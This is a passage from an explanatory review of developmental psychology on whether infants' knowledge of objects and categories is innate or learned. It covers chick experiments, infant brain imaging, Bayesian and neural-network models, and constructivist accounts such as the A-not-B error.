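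Wood and colleagues then tried to teach chicks that object permanence is false. Four chicks grew up watching an object go behind one of two screens and always come out from behind that same screen. Another four always saw it come out from behind the other screen. Each group saw thousands of these events. In the tests, the object went behind a screen and did not come back. All eight chicks, including the four that had never seen an object reappear where it went in, spent more of the first minute beside the screen it had gone behind.

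The group had only four chicks, but each went through many trials (over 700 in the first experiment), and every chick showed the same result. Experience still matters, however. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which chicks that grew up with objects moving in visible jumps developed impaired object permanence, while hidden jumps had no such effect. The chicks in the first experiment had also watched an object move smoothly for four days, which gave them plenty of chance to learn that things move continuously but none to learn about hiding. They then applied continuity to an object they could no longer see, without being trained to do so. So the third premise holds for hiding but is doubtful for continuous motion.

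Other findings limit the conclusions that studies of chicks can support. *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on chickens' minds, reports that chickens are less good at using a ball's direction before it disappeared to predict where it will come to rest. Wood (2019) used an automated method to repeat an earlier study in which newborn chicks had seemed to learn which shapes tend to follow which. No chick showed the ability, even though the method collected more than 250 times as much data per chick. This result is a reason to be cautious about small studies of hatchlings, but it also makes it less likely that chicks learn object permanence quickly from statistics of that kind.

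A chick that has never seen things disappear and return could get the expectation from activity in its own visual system. Before the eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Wood and colleagues point out that these waves are compact and move along continuous paths, rather like objects. Brains also strengthen connections between cells that fire in close succession, and simulated networks that combine the waves with this learning rule develop priors for seeing without any outside input. If chicks' brains do the same, they in effect train themselves before hatching, with a general learning rule and data they generate. An engineer could imitate that by training a network on simulated moving blobs before showing it real video, and would not need to program in the idea that objects persist.

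### Twelve kinds of picture at two months

A recent brain-imaging study is a good test of whether what appears early is innate, because its subjects were very young but had already seen a good deal. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned awake two-month-olds with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They had usable data from 101 infants at two months, 44 at nine months and 17 adults. The infants watched three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, birds, trees and shopping carts.

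The researchers compared the pattern of brain activity for every picture with the pattern for every other. If the brain represents categories, two cats should produce more similar patterns than a cat and a tree. They did, in an area on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise things, even after the researchers controlled for size, colour, elongation and compactness. Patterns there also separated animals from inanimate things. The correlation between the measured patterns and a perfect separation was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. Studies of infants' looking behaviour had found no such distinction before ten months.

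A simple reading of "early means innate" would count all this as unlearned. But two months is a long time for a baby. One that sleeps 16 hours a day has been awake for about 500 hours by then. It is also hard to believe that evolution prepared infants for shopping carts, so if they represent that category, either they learned it or it falls out of more general features of shape. (The published figures average over all 12 categories and don't show whether carts had a pattern of their own.)

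O'Doherty and colleagues also compared the infants' patterns with those of an artificial neural network. A network trained to recognise objects matched the infants better than the same network before training, and so did one trained without labels. A general learner can therefore pick up such categories from images, though this doesn't show that infants acquired them that way. The researchers leave open whether infants learn the categories rapidly or have them from birth, which scans of newborns would help to decide.

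The study also provides little evidence about core knowledge of agents. The rubber duck produced patterns like those of the real animals at every age, including in adults, so the brain area was probably responding to an animal's shape rather than to whether the object was alive. In The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, O'Doherty says that infants can distinguish a cat, but asks whether they know "what it means".

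### Too little development, or too little innate structure

Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that calling an ability "core" discourages people from asking how it develops. They argue that genes and surroundings act together from conception to produce every ability, and that an ability present at birth needs explaining as much as one that appears at a year. If an animal raised without some experience still develops an ability, they argue, this shows only that the experience is probably not directly involved. They also dispute the fourth premise, arguing that a chick's way of tracking objects may differ in important ways from a baby's even if the two have a common origin, as the bones of a bird's wing and a human arm do.

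Moore and Lewkowicz want researchers to treat all stimulation as potentially crucial until experiments rule it out. Spelke replies that no experiment could meet this standard, because the heartbeat is itself stimulation and an animal can't live without it. Experiments, she argues, can only test reasonable alternatives. Moore and Lewkowicz also define learning as any functional change that results from experience. Spelke objects that this definition would count a child's concussion from a fall as learning.

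She makes the stronger argument about method. But the complaint about mechanism still holds, because she only guesses that the object system comes from activity before birth that simulates moving bodies. Anyone who wants to build such a system needs to know how it arises more than whether to call it innate.

The psychologists Rongzhi Liu and Fei Xu question whether core knowledge stays the same through life. In their experiments, adults and preschoolers saw a few events that broke its rules, such as a ball passing through a wall, and became more likely to predict similar events. They gave up rules about agents more readily than rules about objects. Spelke replies that these people changed their explicit beliefs but not the core system underneath. Her reply could fit almost any result, but Liu and Xu suggest testing it by giving people a second task, which should make them fall back on the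 old rules if she is right.

Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, think that six systems are too few. They suggest that innate structure might also include biases of attention, particular motivations, or a basic grasp of the difference between the possible and the actual, and that some of it might appear only well after birth. They argue from the poverty of the stimulus, the idea that experience alone does not contain enough information to produce what people end up knowing. For example, a child with no sense that things could have been otherwise would have no reason to form the idea of what might have been.

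Spelke keeps the list short because of what she calls the curse of a compositional mind. Ten basic concepts can form 120 combinations of three, while a hundred can form 161,700, and the child has to find the useful ones. Margolis and Laurence reply that a learner with only sensory concepts could also go on combining them forever, and that adults have far more concepts than infants without being paralysed by them. They think the child needs additional innate constraints on which combinations to try. Spelke thinks language provides much of the guidance, because the words a child hears most often pick out the concepts that the people around it have found useful.

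## Bayesian accounts and priors that are learned

A child has to combine what it sees and hears with whatever guides its search for useful concepts, whether that is language or innate constraints. Bayesian models describe quantitatively how an ideal learner would do this. They also show how a learner could acquire a prior from experience and then use it to learn other things faster, which makes it harder to tell what is innate.

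### Bayes' rule and the size principle

Suppose someone reaches into a closed box and pulls out a red ball. The box is one of two kinds: mostly red, with nine red balls for every white one, or mostly white, with the opposite mix. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each kind after the draw:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis and d is the data. P(h) is the prior, and P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The sum runs over all the hypotheses, so that the resulting probabilities add up to one. A learner that starts with the two kinds of box at 50 per cent each now gives the mostly red box 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 90 per cent. A learner that thought only one box in ten was mostly red would have reached just 50 per cent. With enough evidence, the different priors hardly matter. If the first five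 balls are four red and one white, the two learners end up at 99.9 and 98.8 per cent.

In the bath toy example, a result could count against a rule only by contradicting it, but Bayes' rule can also separate hypotheses that fit all the data. Suppose a child hears an adult use a new word for a picture of a Dalmatian, and the word could mean either "dog" or "Dalmatian". There are 50 pictures of dogs, ten of them Dalmatians. If the adult picks examples at random from the pictures the word covers, the chance of picking this one is 1 in 50 if the word means "dog" and 1 in 10 if it means "Dalmatian". Each Dalmatian the adult picks therefore favours the narrower meaning by five to one.

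Suppose the child initially considers "dog" four times as likely as "Dalmatian". The probability of "Dalmatian" is then 20 per cent before any examples, 56 per cent after one, 86 per cent after two and 97 per cent after three. "Dog" still fits everything the child has seen, but three Dalmatians in a row would be a strange coincidence if "dog" were correct. Under the size principle, narrow hypotheses gain on broad ones as examples keep falling inside them. The likelihood of n examples that all fall inside a hypothesis is (1 ÷ size of the hypothesis)ⁿ.

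In a 2007 study by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum, three- and four-year-olds who heard a new word for one Dalmatian often extended it to other kinds of dog, but after three Dalmatians they mostly kept it for Dalmatians. This inference depends on how the examples were chosen. If a child picked three Dalmatians because it likes spots, the choice doesn't show that the word applies only to Dalmatians. In a second study, preschoolers narrowed a word's meaning more when a teacher had chosen the examples than when they had chosen the examples themselves.

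### Balls from a box at eight months

Xu and Vashti Garcia had eight-month-olds watch draws from a box much like the one above. *8-month-old infants use intuitive statistics* (Bownds, 2008) quotes their account of one of six experiments. The infants first played with a few red and white ping-pong balls and saw that the box might hold mostly red balls or mostly white ones. In each test, the experimenter shook the closed box, shut her eyes and drew five balls, either four red and one white or four white and one red. She then opened the front of the box to show the contents. Each infant saw the same contents in every test, so one of the two samples was likely and the other was not.

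Denison, Reed and Xu (2012) report a nine-to-one ratio of red to white in the mostly red box. At that ratio, a random draw of five gives four red and one white about 33 per cent of the time, and one red and four white about once in 2,200 draws. The infants looked for an average of 9.9 seconds after the unlikely sample and 7.5 seconds after the likely one.

The infants might only have noticed that a white sample didn't match a box of mostly red balls. Xu and Garcia tested this by having the experimenter take the balls from her pocket instead. The infants looked equally long at both samples, so they evidently cared where the balls had come from.

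In *The Emergence of Probabilistic Reasoning in Very Young Infants*, Denison and colleagues showed infants samples from boxes with a four-to-one mix of pink and yellow balls. Six-month-olds looked longer at the improbable sample, but infants of four and a half months did not. The ability to tell probable samples from improbable ones may develop between those ages, or the younger infants may have found the procedure too hard to follow.

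Either experiment could also overstate what infants compute. A baby that expects mostly red balls because the box has more red than white would pass without understanding proportions. Experimenters can test whether infants use number or proportion by offering them a choice between a jar with more of their favourite objects and a jar with a higher proportion of them. Denison and Xu reported in 2014 that infants of 10 to 12 months chose by proportion. But *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?*, which reviews findings on infants and older children, describes the evidence as inconsistent.

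### Expectations that change with time

A stronger test of the Bayesian account is whether infants' expectations vary by degrees, as probabilities do. In *Pure reasoning in 12-month-old infants as probabilistic inference* (2011), Ernő Téglás, Edward Vul and colleagues showed infants several objects bouncing around inside a container with an opening. In one version, three objects were blue and one was red. A cover then hid the scene, and one object left through the opening.

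How surprising an object's exit should be depends on how long the objects were covered. According to MIT News, after 0.04 seconds the objects can't have moved far, so the one nearest the opening should leave first, whatever its colour. After two seconds they have had time to mix, so any of the four could leave first, with a three in four chance that it is blue and a one in four chance that it is red. Infants looked longer when a distant object left first after the short delay and when the red object left first after the long one. At delays in between, both distance and the number of objects of each colour affected how long they looked.

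The researchers also built a model that took in the number of each kind of object, their positions and the length of the delay. They gave it general principles of how objects move, including that they don't vanish or jump from place to place. The model simulated the hidden scene many times and counted how often each kind of object left first. The rarer the outcome, the longer it predicted infants would look. Its predictions closely matched infants' looking times across a dozen scenarios.

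These results are better evidence for graded expectations than any single comparison of two events, because average looking time varied with the calculated probability across many conditions. It is less clear that each infant was calculating probabilities. If every baby ran one rough simulation and was either surprised or not, the average over many babies could vary just as smoothly. The results also don't show where the principles of object motion come from, because the researchers took them from Spelke's work and built them into the model from the start. Spelke welcomed the model because it might explain how learning could be both fast and flexible. Core systems seemed to her too rigid to explain this, and systems that can learn almost anything seemed too slow.

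### Overhypotheses and bags of marbles

Goodman gave the standard example of a learned prior. You empty several bags of marbles and find that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. If you then draw one black marble from a new bag, you will probably expect the rest of that bag to be black too. You have learned an overhypothesis, a generalisation about what kinds of hypotheses are likely, which serves as a prior for the next bag.

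A Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient way to express a prior about the share of black marbles in a bag. Here a and b work like counts of black and white marbles that the learner has already drawn. If the learner then draws a black marble, the probability that the next is black is (a + 1) ÷ (a + b + 1).

Two learners each draw one black marble from a new bag. The first knows nothing about bags and might start with the prior Beta(1, 1), which treats every proportion of black marbles as equally likely. It predicts that the next marble will be black with probability 2 ÷ 3. The second has seen only single-colour bags and might start with Beta(0.05, 0.05), which puts most of the probability on bags that are almost entirely one colour. It predicts black with probability 1.05 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.95.

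To see how a learner could get from one prior to the other, suppose it starts undecided between them. Two marbles drawn from the same bag should match with probability 0.95 if bags are usually uniform and 0.67 if any mix is equally likely. Each matching pair multiplies the odds in favour of uniform bags by about 1.43, so after ten such bags the odds are 36 to 1. Drawing only one marble per bag gives no evidence about which prior is right, because that marble is as likely to be black as white under either. The table shows the odds after 64 marbles, when every bag has turned out to be uniform.

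| Bags | Marbles drawn from each | Odds that bags are usually uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 32 | 2 | about 97,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 32 | about 180 to 1 |

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, built a fuller version that considers every degree of uniformity and every average colour. It is hierarchical because it learns on two levels at once, about each bag and about bags in general. They gave it ten all-white and ten all-black bags, then one black marble from a new bag. It estimated that 99 per cent of the marbles in the new bag were black. A version that could not revise its prior estimated 75 per cent. After 20 bags of mixed colours, that version gave the same estimate, while the full model sensibly estimated that the new bag held more white marbles than black.

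Children seem to learn something similar about names. By two years old they tend to extend a new name to things of the same shape rather than the same colour or texture, which psychologists call the shape bias. Linda Smith and colleagues produced this bias early by teaching 17-month-olds four made-up names over eight weeks. Each name went with two objects that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. Afterwards, when the children heard a new name for an object, they chose another object of the same shape 70 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent in a replication. The children's everyday vocabularies also grew faster than usual. Kemp and colleagues' model learned the bias from the same few objects.

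In *Acquiring Word Learning Biases*, Sim, Yuan and Xu taught three-year-olds a bias towards a feature other than shape, in one short session with few objects. This is some evidence against the possibility that the shape training only brought out an existing preference because shape is what children notice most.

Kemp and colleagues also found that a model can learn a general pattern before it learns the particulars. They gave the model two marbles from each of 32 bags, and 22 of the pairs were mixed. Its estimate of how mixed bags usually are became fairly certain, while its estimates for individual bags remained uncertain. They suggest that a child might likewise learn that objects hold together before it knows much about any one object. If so, abstract knowledge that appears early may seem innate only because infants learn it quickly. This weakens the argument that knowledge is innate because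 it appears early, though it doesn't explain how the chicks found hidden objects when they had never seen anything hidden.

### Four boxes at nine months

In *Induction, Overhypothesis, and the Origin of Abstract Knowledge*, Dewar and Xu (2010) tested whether infants form overhypotheses. Nine-month-olds watched an experimenter close her eyes and draw four objects from each of three boxes. Objects from the same box had the same shape but different colours, with balls in the first box, cubes in the second and pyramids in the third. She then drew a star from a fourth box, followed by either another star or a ball. An infant who had learned the overhypothesis that each box holds one shape should find the ball surprising.

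In the control condition, the infants saw the same objects end up in the same places, but the experimenter took the ball from the first box, where balls belonged. A second experiment swapped the roles of shape and colour. In a third, the experimenter drew nothing from the first three boxes, to check whether infants simply expect two objects from the same box to match.

| What the infants saw | Looking when the two objects differed (seconds) | Looking when they matched (seconds) |
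|---|---|---|
| Shape: odd object came from the new box | 14.3 | 11.3 |
| Shape: odd object came from the first box | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| Shape: no draws from the other boxes | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| Colour: odd object came from the new box | 11.4 | 8.7 |
| Colour: odd object came from the first box | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| Colour: no draws from the other boxes | 7.8 | 7.6 |

The infants looked longer at the mismatch only when they had seen the other boxes' contents and the odd object came from the new box. They needed twelve objects to learn this, far less data than a neural network usually gets. The evidence is stronger for shape than for colour, because in the colour experiments the difference between infants who had seen the other boxes' contents and those who had not could easily have arisen by chance. Each group had only 12 to 24 infants, so a larger replication would be useful.

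### Where the top-level prior comes from

Even if nine-month-olds can learn a prior from three boxes, this does not show that they could learn all their priors this way, or settle the argument between nativists and empiricists, because the marble model had several assumptions built in. Kemp and colleagues specified in advance that marbles come in bags and that colour is worth tracking. When they applied the model to names, they assumed that it could recognise a new shape as a shape. They also gave it a weak initial expectation that bags are uniform, though they report that changing the strength of this expectation made little difference to the pattern of results.

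They acknowledge that "any account of induction must rely on some initial knowledge". They hope that by adding levels, modellers can move the built-in knowledge up to a prior so simple that nobody would object to calling it innate. In *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2010) think this could bring the models close to the classical empiricist view that abstract knowledge comes from data.

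Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, argues that Bayesian models support neither nativism nor empiricism, because a prior can be as specific or as general as the modeller likes. He points out that people made the same claims for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, when networks first learned things that had seemed unlearnable. In his view, the advantage of a Bayesian model is that the modeller has to write down the hypotheses and the prior, so critics can see what is built in and argue about it.

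Colombo's main example is the assumption that light comes from above, which helps people judge from shading whether a shape is a bump or a dent. Chickens raised in cages lit from below still behaved as though light came from above, which suggests that the assumption is innate in chickens. In people it is more flexible. Adults who touched shapes that seemed to be lit from the side came to assume that light came from further towards that side. In children, the assumption seems to gain influence gradually over years. Colombo concludes that there is no good reason to call it innate in humans.

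That conclusion goes a little too far, because an innate prior could also change with evidence, as priors are supposed to do. But the contrast is a problem for arguments that generalize from chicks to babies, because the same assumption may be fixed in one species and modifiable by learning in another.

A deeper problem is that Bayes' rule only moves probability around among hypotheses that the learner can already represent, and a hypothesis that starts with zero probability can never gain any. In Scientific American's *An AI That Knows the World Like Children Do*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik writes that setting out the right hypotheses for a Bayesian system takes a lot of work. She thinks children can learn from a few examples, as such systems do, but can also extract concepts they did not start with. Xu's rational constructivism is an attempt to explain how children do this.

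Kemp and colleagues reply that "hypothesis space" has two meanings. It can mean the set of ideas a learner is currently considering, which grows, or the set of all ideas it could ever reach from any possible experience, which is fixed by definition. A child never goes beyond its hypothesis space in the second sense, but the same is true of a randomly wired neural network, so this kind of innateness is trivial. Nativists and empiricists can still disagree about which hypotheses the learner reaches easily, and whether those are the ones about objects, number and minds.

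### Are the priors fitted after the fact?

Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued in 2011 that many Bayesian models of thinking rest on very little evidence about the brain or the environment. A modeller who is free to choose the hypotheses and the prior can make Bayes' rule fit almost any behaviour, so a good fit is weak evidence of how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis similarly called such models "just-so stories" in 2012, and added that researchers seldom check whether a simpler, non-Bayesian explanation would fit equally well.

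Defenders, including Nick Chater and Thomas Griffiths, answered that Bayesian inference is a framework for building theories, which no single experiment can refute, although experiments can refute the models built with it. They also denied believing that people reason perfectly. Kemp and colleagues' marble model supports the first point, because one of its predictions failed. It predicts that children taught with the same objects but without names should extend the shape bias to new categories, provided they understood which objects belonged together. Smith and colleagues taught some children this way, and those children did not extend the bias.

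Another way to answer the charge is to measure the prior independently. In 2006, Griffiths and Tenenbaum looked up real figures for quantities such as lifespans and film earnings, then asked people to guess a total from part of it, such as how long a man of a given age would live. The typical guesses were close to what Bayes' rule gives with the real figures as the prior. But Michael Mozer and colleagues showed in 2008 that people who each remembered only a couple of cases could, as a group, produce much the same averages. The same doubt applies to average infant looking times.

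This check is harder to make with infants because nobody can look up what a one-year-old has seen. Dewar and Xu instead supplied the relevant experience in the laboratory and varied it to see whether the expectation went away. Their experiment shows that infants can learn a general expectation and apply it to objects they haven't seen before, which is what matters most for the argument about innateness. It doesn't show that infants follow Bayes' rule, since a simpler rule such as "expect the next box to be like the others" would explain the result equally well.

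### Putting a prior into a neural network

A neural network has no list of hypotheses with probabilities beside them, so it isn't obvious how to give it a particular prior. R. Thomas McCoy and Griffiths found a way to do so in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). They used meta-learning, in which a system practises on many small tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. It worked as follows:

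1. They wrote down a prior over artificial languages. A random procedure builds each language out of simple operations, such as repeating a pattern or nesting one inside another. One such language contains the strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on.
2. They drew a large number of languages from this prior.
3. For each language, they made a copy of the network, trained the copy on some strings from that language and tested it on others.
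4. They adjusted the original network's starting connections so that a copy would do better after the same training.

After many rounds, the network's starting connections suited it to learning the kinds of language the prior favours, although it contained no explicit rules. It could then learn an artificial language from a few examples, roughly as well as a Bayesian model with the same prior. An otherwise identical network with random starting connections needed far more examples.

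McCoy and Griffiths then trained both networks on millions of words of English that adults had spoken to children, more than the Bayesian model can handle. The network with the prior did better on recursion, in which phrases contain other phrases, and on priming, in which one sentence makes another with the same structure easier to predict. It was only slightly better overall at predicting English text, which is unsurprising because the artificial languages resemble English in only a few respects.

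The method is closely related to the marble model. Erin Grant and colleagues showed in 2018 that this type of meta-learning approximates inference in a hierarchical Bayesian model, with the starting connections serving as the general beliefs about bags. It also resembles the idea that a chick's visual system trains itself on waves of activity before hatching. In both cases, practice produces a learner that is already specialised when its real experience begins. The finished network is therefore nativist about language by Long's definition. But the researchers had to put the specialisation into the practice data, which they could do only because they already knew which patterns they wanted the network to favour.

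## Constructivist accounts of how infants build knowledge

McCoy and Griffiths could choose practice languages for their network because they already knew what they wanted it to learn. Nobody designs an infant's practice, but constructivists think infants still get much of their mental structure by looking, reaching and moving around in a world that responds to them. The psychologist Linda Smith, whose team taught toddlers the shape bias, defends a version of this idea called the embodiment hypothesis, which holds that intelligence emerges from interaction with an environment and "as a result of sensory-motor activity" (Smith, 2005).

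Later constructivists agree with Piaget that infants build their knowledge, but many have given up his fixed stages and the late ages he gave for infants' abilities, because they accept that babies of a few months already respond to hidden objects. Moore and Meltzoff (2009), for example, think that object permanence grows out of an earlier problem, which is to work out whether the object that comes out from behind a screen is the one that went in. In their view, babies learn this mainly from watching objects disappear and return, so they need not have searched for anything.

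### A memory too weak to reach with

Constructivists still have to explain why babies look longer at impossible events with hidden objects months before they search for hidden toys. In *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997) tested Baillargeon's suggestion that young babies fail to search only because they can't combine two actions into a plan, by first teaching babies the necessary action.

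Twelve infants, all seven months old, learned to pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. The experimenter then put a transparent or opaque screen in front of the far end of the towel, with either a toy or nothing behind it. Pulling the towel was equally hard in every case, so a baby whose only problem was planning should have pulled for a hidden toy as often as for a visible one.

Two more experiments, with 12 new babies each, replaced the towel with a button that made the toy slide down a ramp. The button worked at once and the toy slid under the screen, so it no longer mattered whether babies thought the opaque screen was a wall or needed to see the toy getting closer. In the last experiment, babies also had equal practice with both screens. The table shows how many more times, out of seven, babies pulled or pressed when there was a toy than when there was none.

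| Task | Transparent screen | Opaque screen |
|---|---|---|
| Towel | 2.75 | 0.67 |
| Button | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Button, equal practice with both screens | 1.75 | 0.08 |

With the opaque screen, babies pressed the button about as often whether or not there was a toy. The groups were small, and another 28 babies dropped out because they never mastered the action. The differences between screens in the first two experiments would also narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance on a two-sided test, though the difference in the third was clear. Together, the results make it unlikely that planning alone explains the gap.

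Munakata and colleagues think instead that a baby's memory of a hidden object comes in degrees, and that looking requires less of it than reaching. They built a small neural network to show how this could work:

1. The network receives a simple scene one moment at a time. A barrier slides in front of a ball, stays there for a while and slides back. In other scenes there is no ball.
2. At each moment the network predicts what will appear next. Its 15 internal units receive the current scene and also their own previous state, so a trace of the ball can survive while the barrier covers it. Networks that feed back into themselves like this are called recurrent.
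3. A learning rule adjusts the connections to reduce the difference between the prediction and what actually appears.

The network had no programmed rule that objects persist. It first learned to predict the ball's return after short periods of hiding, and later after longer ones. As training went on, its internal activity for a hidden ball came to resemble its activity for a visible one.

The model had a second output to represent reaching, which started learning later and learned at a tenth of the speed. Partway through training, the first output predicted the return of hidden balls, while the second responded to visible balls but hardly at all to hidden ones. Seven-month-olds show the same pattern.

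The researchers then froze the connections to the reaching output and kept training the rest of the network. The reaching output's response to hidden balls still improved about as much as in the complete network, so a stronger memory was enough to improve reaching. When they froze the memory instead, the reaching output improved less and still did badly after long delays.

This explanation also fits the finding that five-month-olds reach for an object in the dark, months before they will uncover one in the light. In the dark, infants see nothing that conflicts with their faint memory of the object, whereas a cover is visible evidence that something else is there.

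The network doesn't explain why reaching should need a stronger memory, because its designers manually slowed its reaching output. They acknowledge that looking and reaching might depend on separate memories in different parts of the visual system, and that they have no evidence against this. The network did almost as well with five new objects as with the 30 it had trained on, but the researchers concede that it would mostly fail if the barrier came from the other side or the ball was in a new place. They expect more varied experience to fix this, but Marcus doubts that a network could generalise widely enough without a built-in principle.

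### The A-not-B error as a contest between two places

By the time babies make the A-not-B error, they already search for hidden toys, so weak memory can't be the whole explanation. The psychologist Adele Diamond proposed that they know the toy is at B but can't suppress the reach to A that has just worked. Munakata and colleagues list findings that don't fit this proposal. Babies make the error even when they have only watched someone hide and reveal the toy at A and have never reached for it there. When the toy was in plain view and there was a third hiding place, babies who went wrong chose the third place as often as A, so some errors with a visible toy may be random slips.

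Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001), in *The dynamics of embodiment*, explained the error without any concept of an object. Their model is a dynamic field, which gives every possible direction of reach a level of activation that changes from moment to moment. When the baby is allowed to reach, it reaches in the most active direction. Three things feed into the field:

- the two covers, which support A and B equally throughout
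- the cue, when the experimenter draws attention to one place, which is strong but brief
- the memory of earlier reaches, which builds up at A

In simplified form, the activation u in direction x changes according to this equation:

τ × du(x)/dt = −u(x) + h + S(x) + interaction(x)

S(x) is the sum of the three inputs, h is the field's resting level, and τ sets how quickly activation changes. The term −u(x) makes activation fade when nothing supports it. The interaction term makes strongly active directions excite their neighbours and inhibit distant ones, so A and B compete.

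An example with invented numbers, ignoring the interaction, shows why delay matters. Suppose each earlier reach adds 0.2 to A, and hiding the toy at B adds 3 to B, which then halves every second. After six reaches to A, the baby has 1.2 at A. If it can reach after one second, B is at 1.5 and the baby reaches for B. After two seconds, B is at 0.75 and the baby reaches for A. With only two earlier reaches, A would be at 0.4, and the baby would still reach for B after two seconds.

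Thelen and colleagues model older infants by raising the resting level of activation. The cue then raises activation at B enough for neighbouring directions to keep one another active, so the activation continues after the cue ends. This fits Diamond's observation that babies under seven and a half months make the A-not-B error after delays of less than two seconds, while older babies can cope with longer delays.

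The model predicts that babies will make the error even when there is no toy. Smith, Thelen and two colleagues reported in 1999 that babies do this when an experimenter only draws their attention to one cover and then the other. The researchers also had babies sit while reaching for A and stand while reaching for B. The memory of a seated reach should influence a standing one less, and babies who changed posture searched as well as 12-month-olds. Standing up gives a baby no information about where a toy is, so this result is hard to explain if the error comes from a mistaken belief about objects. Later experiments supported the model's further prediction that babies need a more eye-catching cue to reach for B after a longer delay.

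Michel (2001), in *What is embodied*, questioned whether such tasks still show Piaget's error or only how babies learn to respond after a delay. The doubt is reasonable, because babies might track an object when there is one but not when there is none. The model also doesn't easily explain why some babies erred after only watching. That would require assuming that watching someone hide a toy makes a baby plan a reach, and that the plan leaves a memory. And the model doesn't explain development, since the modellers raise the resting level themselves.

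Munakata later proposed a model that also explains the A-not-B error as a competition, but between two kinds of memory. Earlier trials at A leave latent traces, or lasting changes in the network's connections. The memory of the toy at B is an active trace, which lasts only as long as the activity that holds it and gets stronger with development. The model can explain why babies who only watched the earlier trials also make the error, because seeing the toy at A changes connections too. It also links the error to the looking results, since the same active memory could support both reaching and looking.

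### What movement does to a baby's experience

If standing up can change where a baby searches, learning to sit, crawl and walk might change what it learns. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes the work of Chen Yu, a psychologist who fits children and parents with head-mounted eye trackers. Yu first tried the equipment on his own children and found that they often couldn't see what he was pointing at. In a later study, in which parents and toddlers shared a picture book, the toddlers' pointing made a word's meaning clearer than their parents' pointing did. The toddlers also learned words more efficiently when they led.

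Posture also affects what babies see. In 2014 Kari Kretch, John Franchak and Karen Adolph reported that crawling babies see a lot of floor, while walking babies see more of the room. Sitting up frees a baby's hands to turn things over. Kasey Soska, Adolph and Scott Johnson found in 2010 that babies with more practice at sitting and at turning objects while looking at them were more likely to expect an object to have a solid back they had not seen.

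In the study closest to Piaget's question, published in 1988, Rosanne Kermoian and Joseph Campos found that babies of eight and a half months who could crawl were better at finding hidden objects than babies of the same age who could not. Babies who couldn't crawl but had spent time in a wheeled walker also did better. Early maturity is a less likely explanation for their success because their parents had put them in the walker, though the parents may have differed in other ways.

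These studies are good evidence that babies' own movement affects how well they search and what they learn about the shapes of objects. They don't show that movement produces babies' first expectation that hidden objects persist, which they seem to have before they can sit.

### Xu's rational constructivism

Xu (2019), in *Towards a Rational Constructivist Theory of Cognitive Development*, proposes that infants start with much more. They have "proto-conceptual primitives" for objects, number, agents, space and causes. Most of these correspond to Spelke's core systems, and Xu agrees that they are abstract and last into adulthood. But she doesn't think they are concepts yet, because she requires a concept to have a form that can support language, meaning that it can combine freely with other concepts as words do in a sentence.

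In one study Xu cites, nine-month-olds learned that an object changed colour behind one screen and pattern behind another, but they did not seem to expect both changes when an object went behind the two screens in turn. Xu also points to toddlers of two and a half who watched a ball drop behind a screen that hid a solid shelf. They searched below the shelf as often as above it, though four-month-olds look longer when a ball seems to have fallen through one. The toddlers' failure is weaker evidence, because it could be due to the difficulty of searching. The first result bears more directly on Xu's claim, but the study only failed to find an ability, and it used an unusual rule.

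Three kinds of learning then turn the primitives into adult ideas:

- **Language and symbols** give the primitives a form in which they can combine. Deaf children with hearing parents, who often meet sign language late, are also late to pass tests about other people's false beliefs. Deaf children with deaf parents are not.
- **Bayesian learning**, including the statistical inferences that infants make about balls in boxes, revises beliefs that the child already has.
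- **Constructive thinking**, such as analogy, explanation and thought experiments, produces new hypotheses.

Bayes' rule can't create a hypothesis, so Xu proposes that children do so through constructive thinking. Her best example is a grain of rice, which young children often say weighs nothing because they can't feel its weight. By eight or nine, children work out that each grain must weigh a little, even if they have never weighed one, because a heap of rice has weight and is made only of grains.

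The example shows that a child can change its mind by reasoning, without new data. It is less clear that the child gains an idea it could not have had before, since it must already be able to consider "weighs a little" as an alternative to "weighs nothing". Xu doesn't give a procedure for generating new concepts, and she lists the difference in form between primitives and adult theories as an open question. A designer could not yet build a machine from this part of the theory.

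Xu shares Piaget's view that children direct their own learning. In a study she cites, babies who saw an object apparently pass through something solid paid more attention to the object and tried to reproduce the effect. They also learned a new fact about it faster than they did about an object that had behaved normally. But young children can discover only so much alone. Two- and three-year-olds who played freely with blocks that set off toy machines learned as much as children taught by an adult, but 19-month-olds needed help.

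### Innate representations, architectures and timing

Xu and Munakata are both constructivists, but they disagree about what infants start with. In *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), Jeffrey Elman, Elizabeth Bates and four colleagues separated three things that people might mean by calling something innate:

- **Representations.** The connections that encode particular knowledge are in place before the relevant experience. In a neural network, this would mean setting the connection strengths in advance.
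- **Architecture.** The kinds of cells, the number of layers and the links between regions are in place, but experience determines what they represent.
- **Timing.** Development determines when each part matures and when each kind of input arrives.

Elman and colleagues thought that innate representations were rare in the cortex, because genes could not specify so many connections one by one. They also cited experiments that redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, where cells came to respond to visual patterns. Neither argument rules out innate knowledge elsewhere in the brain, or a growth rule that produces useful connections without specifying each one.

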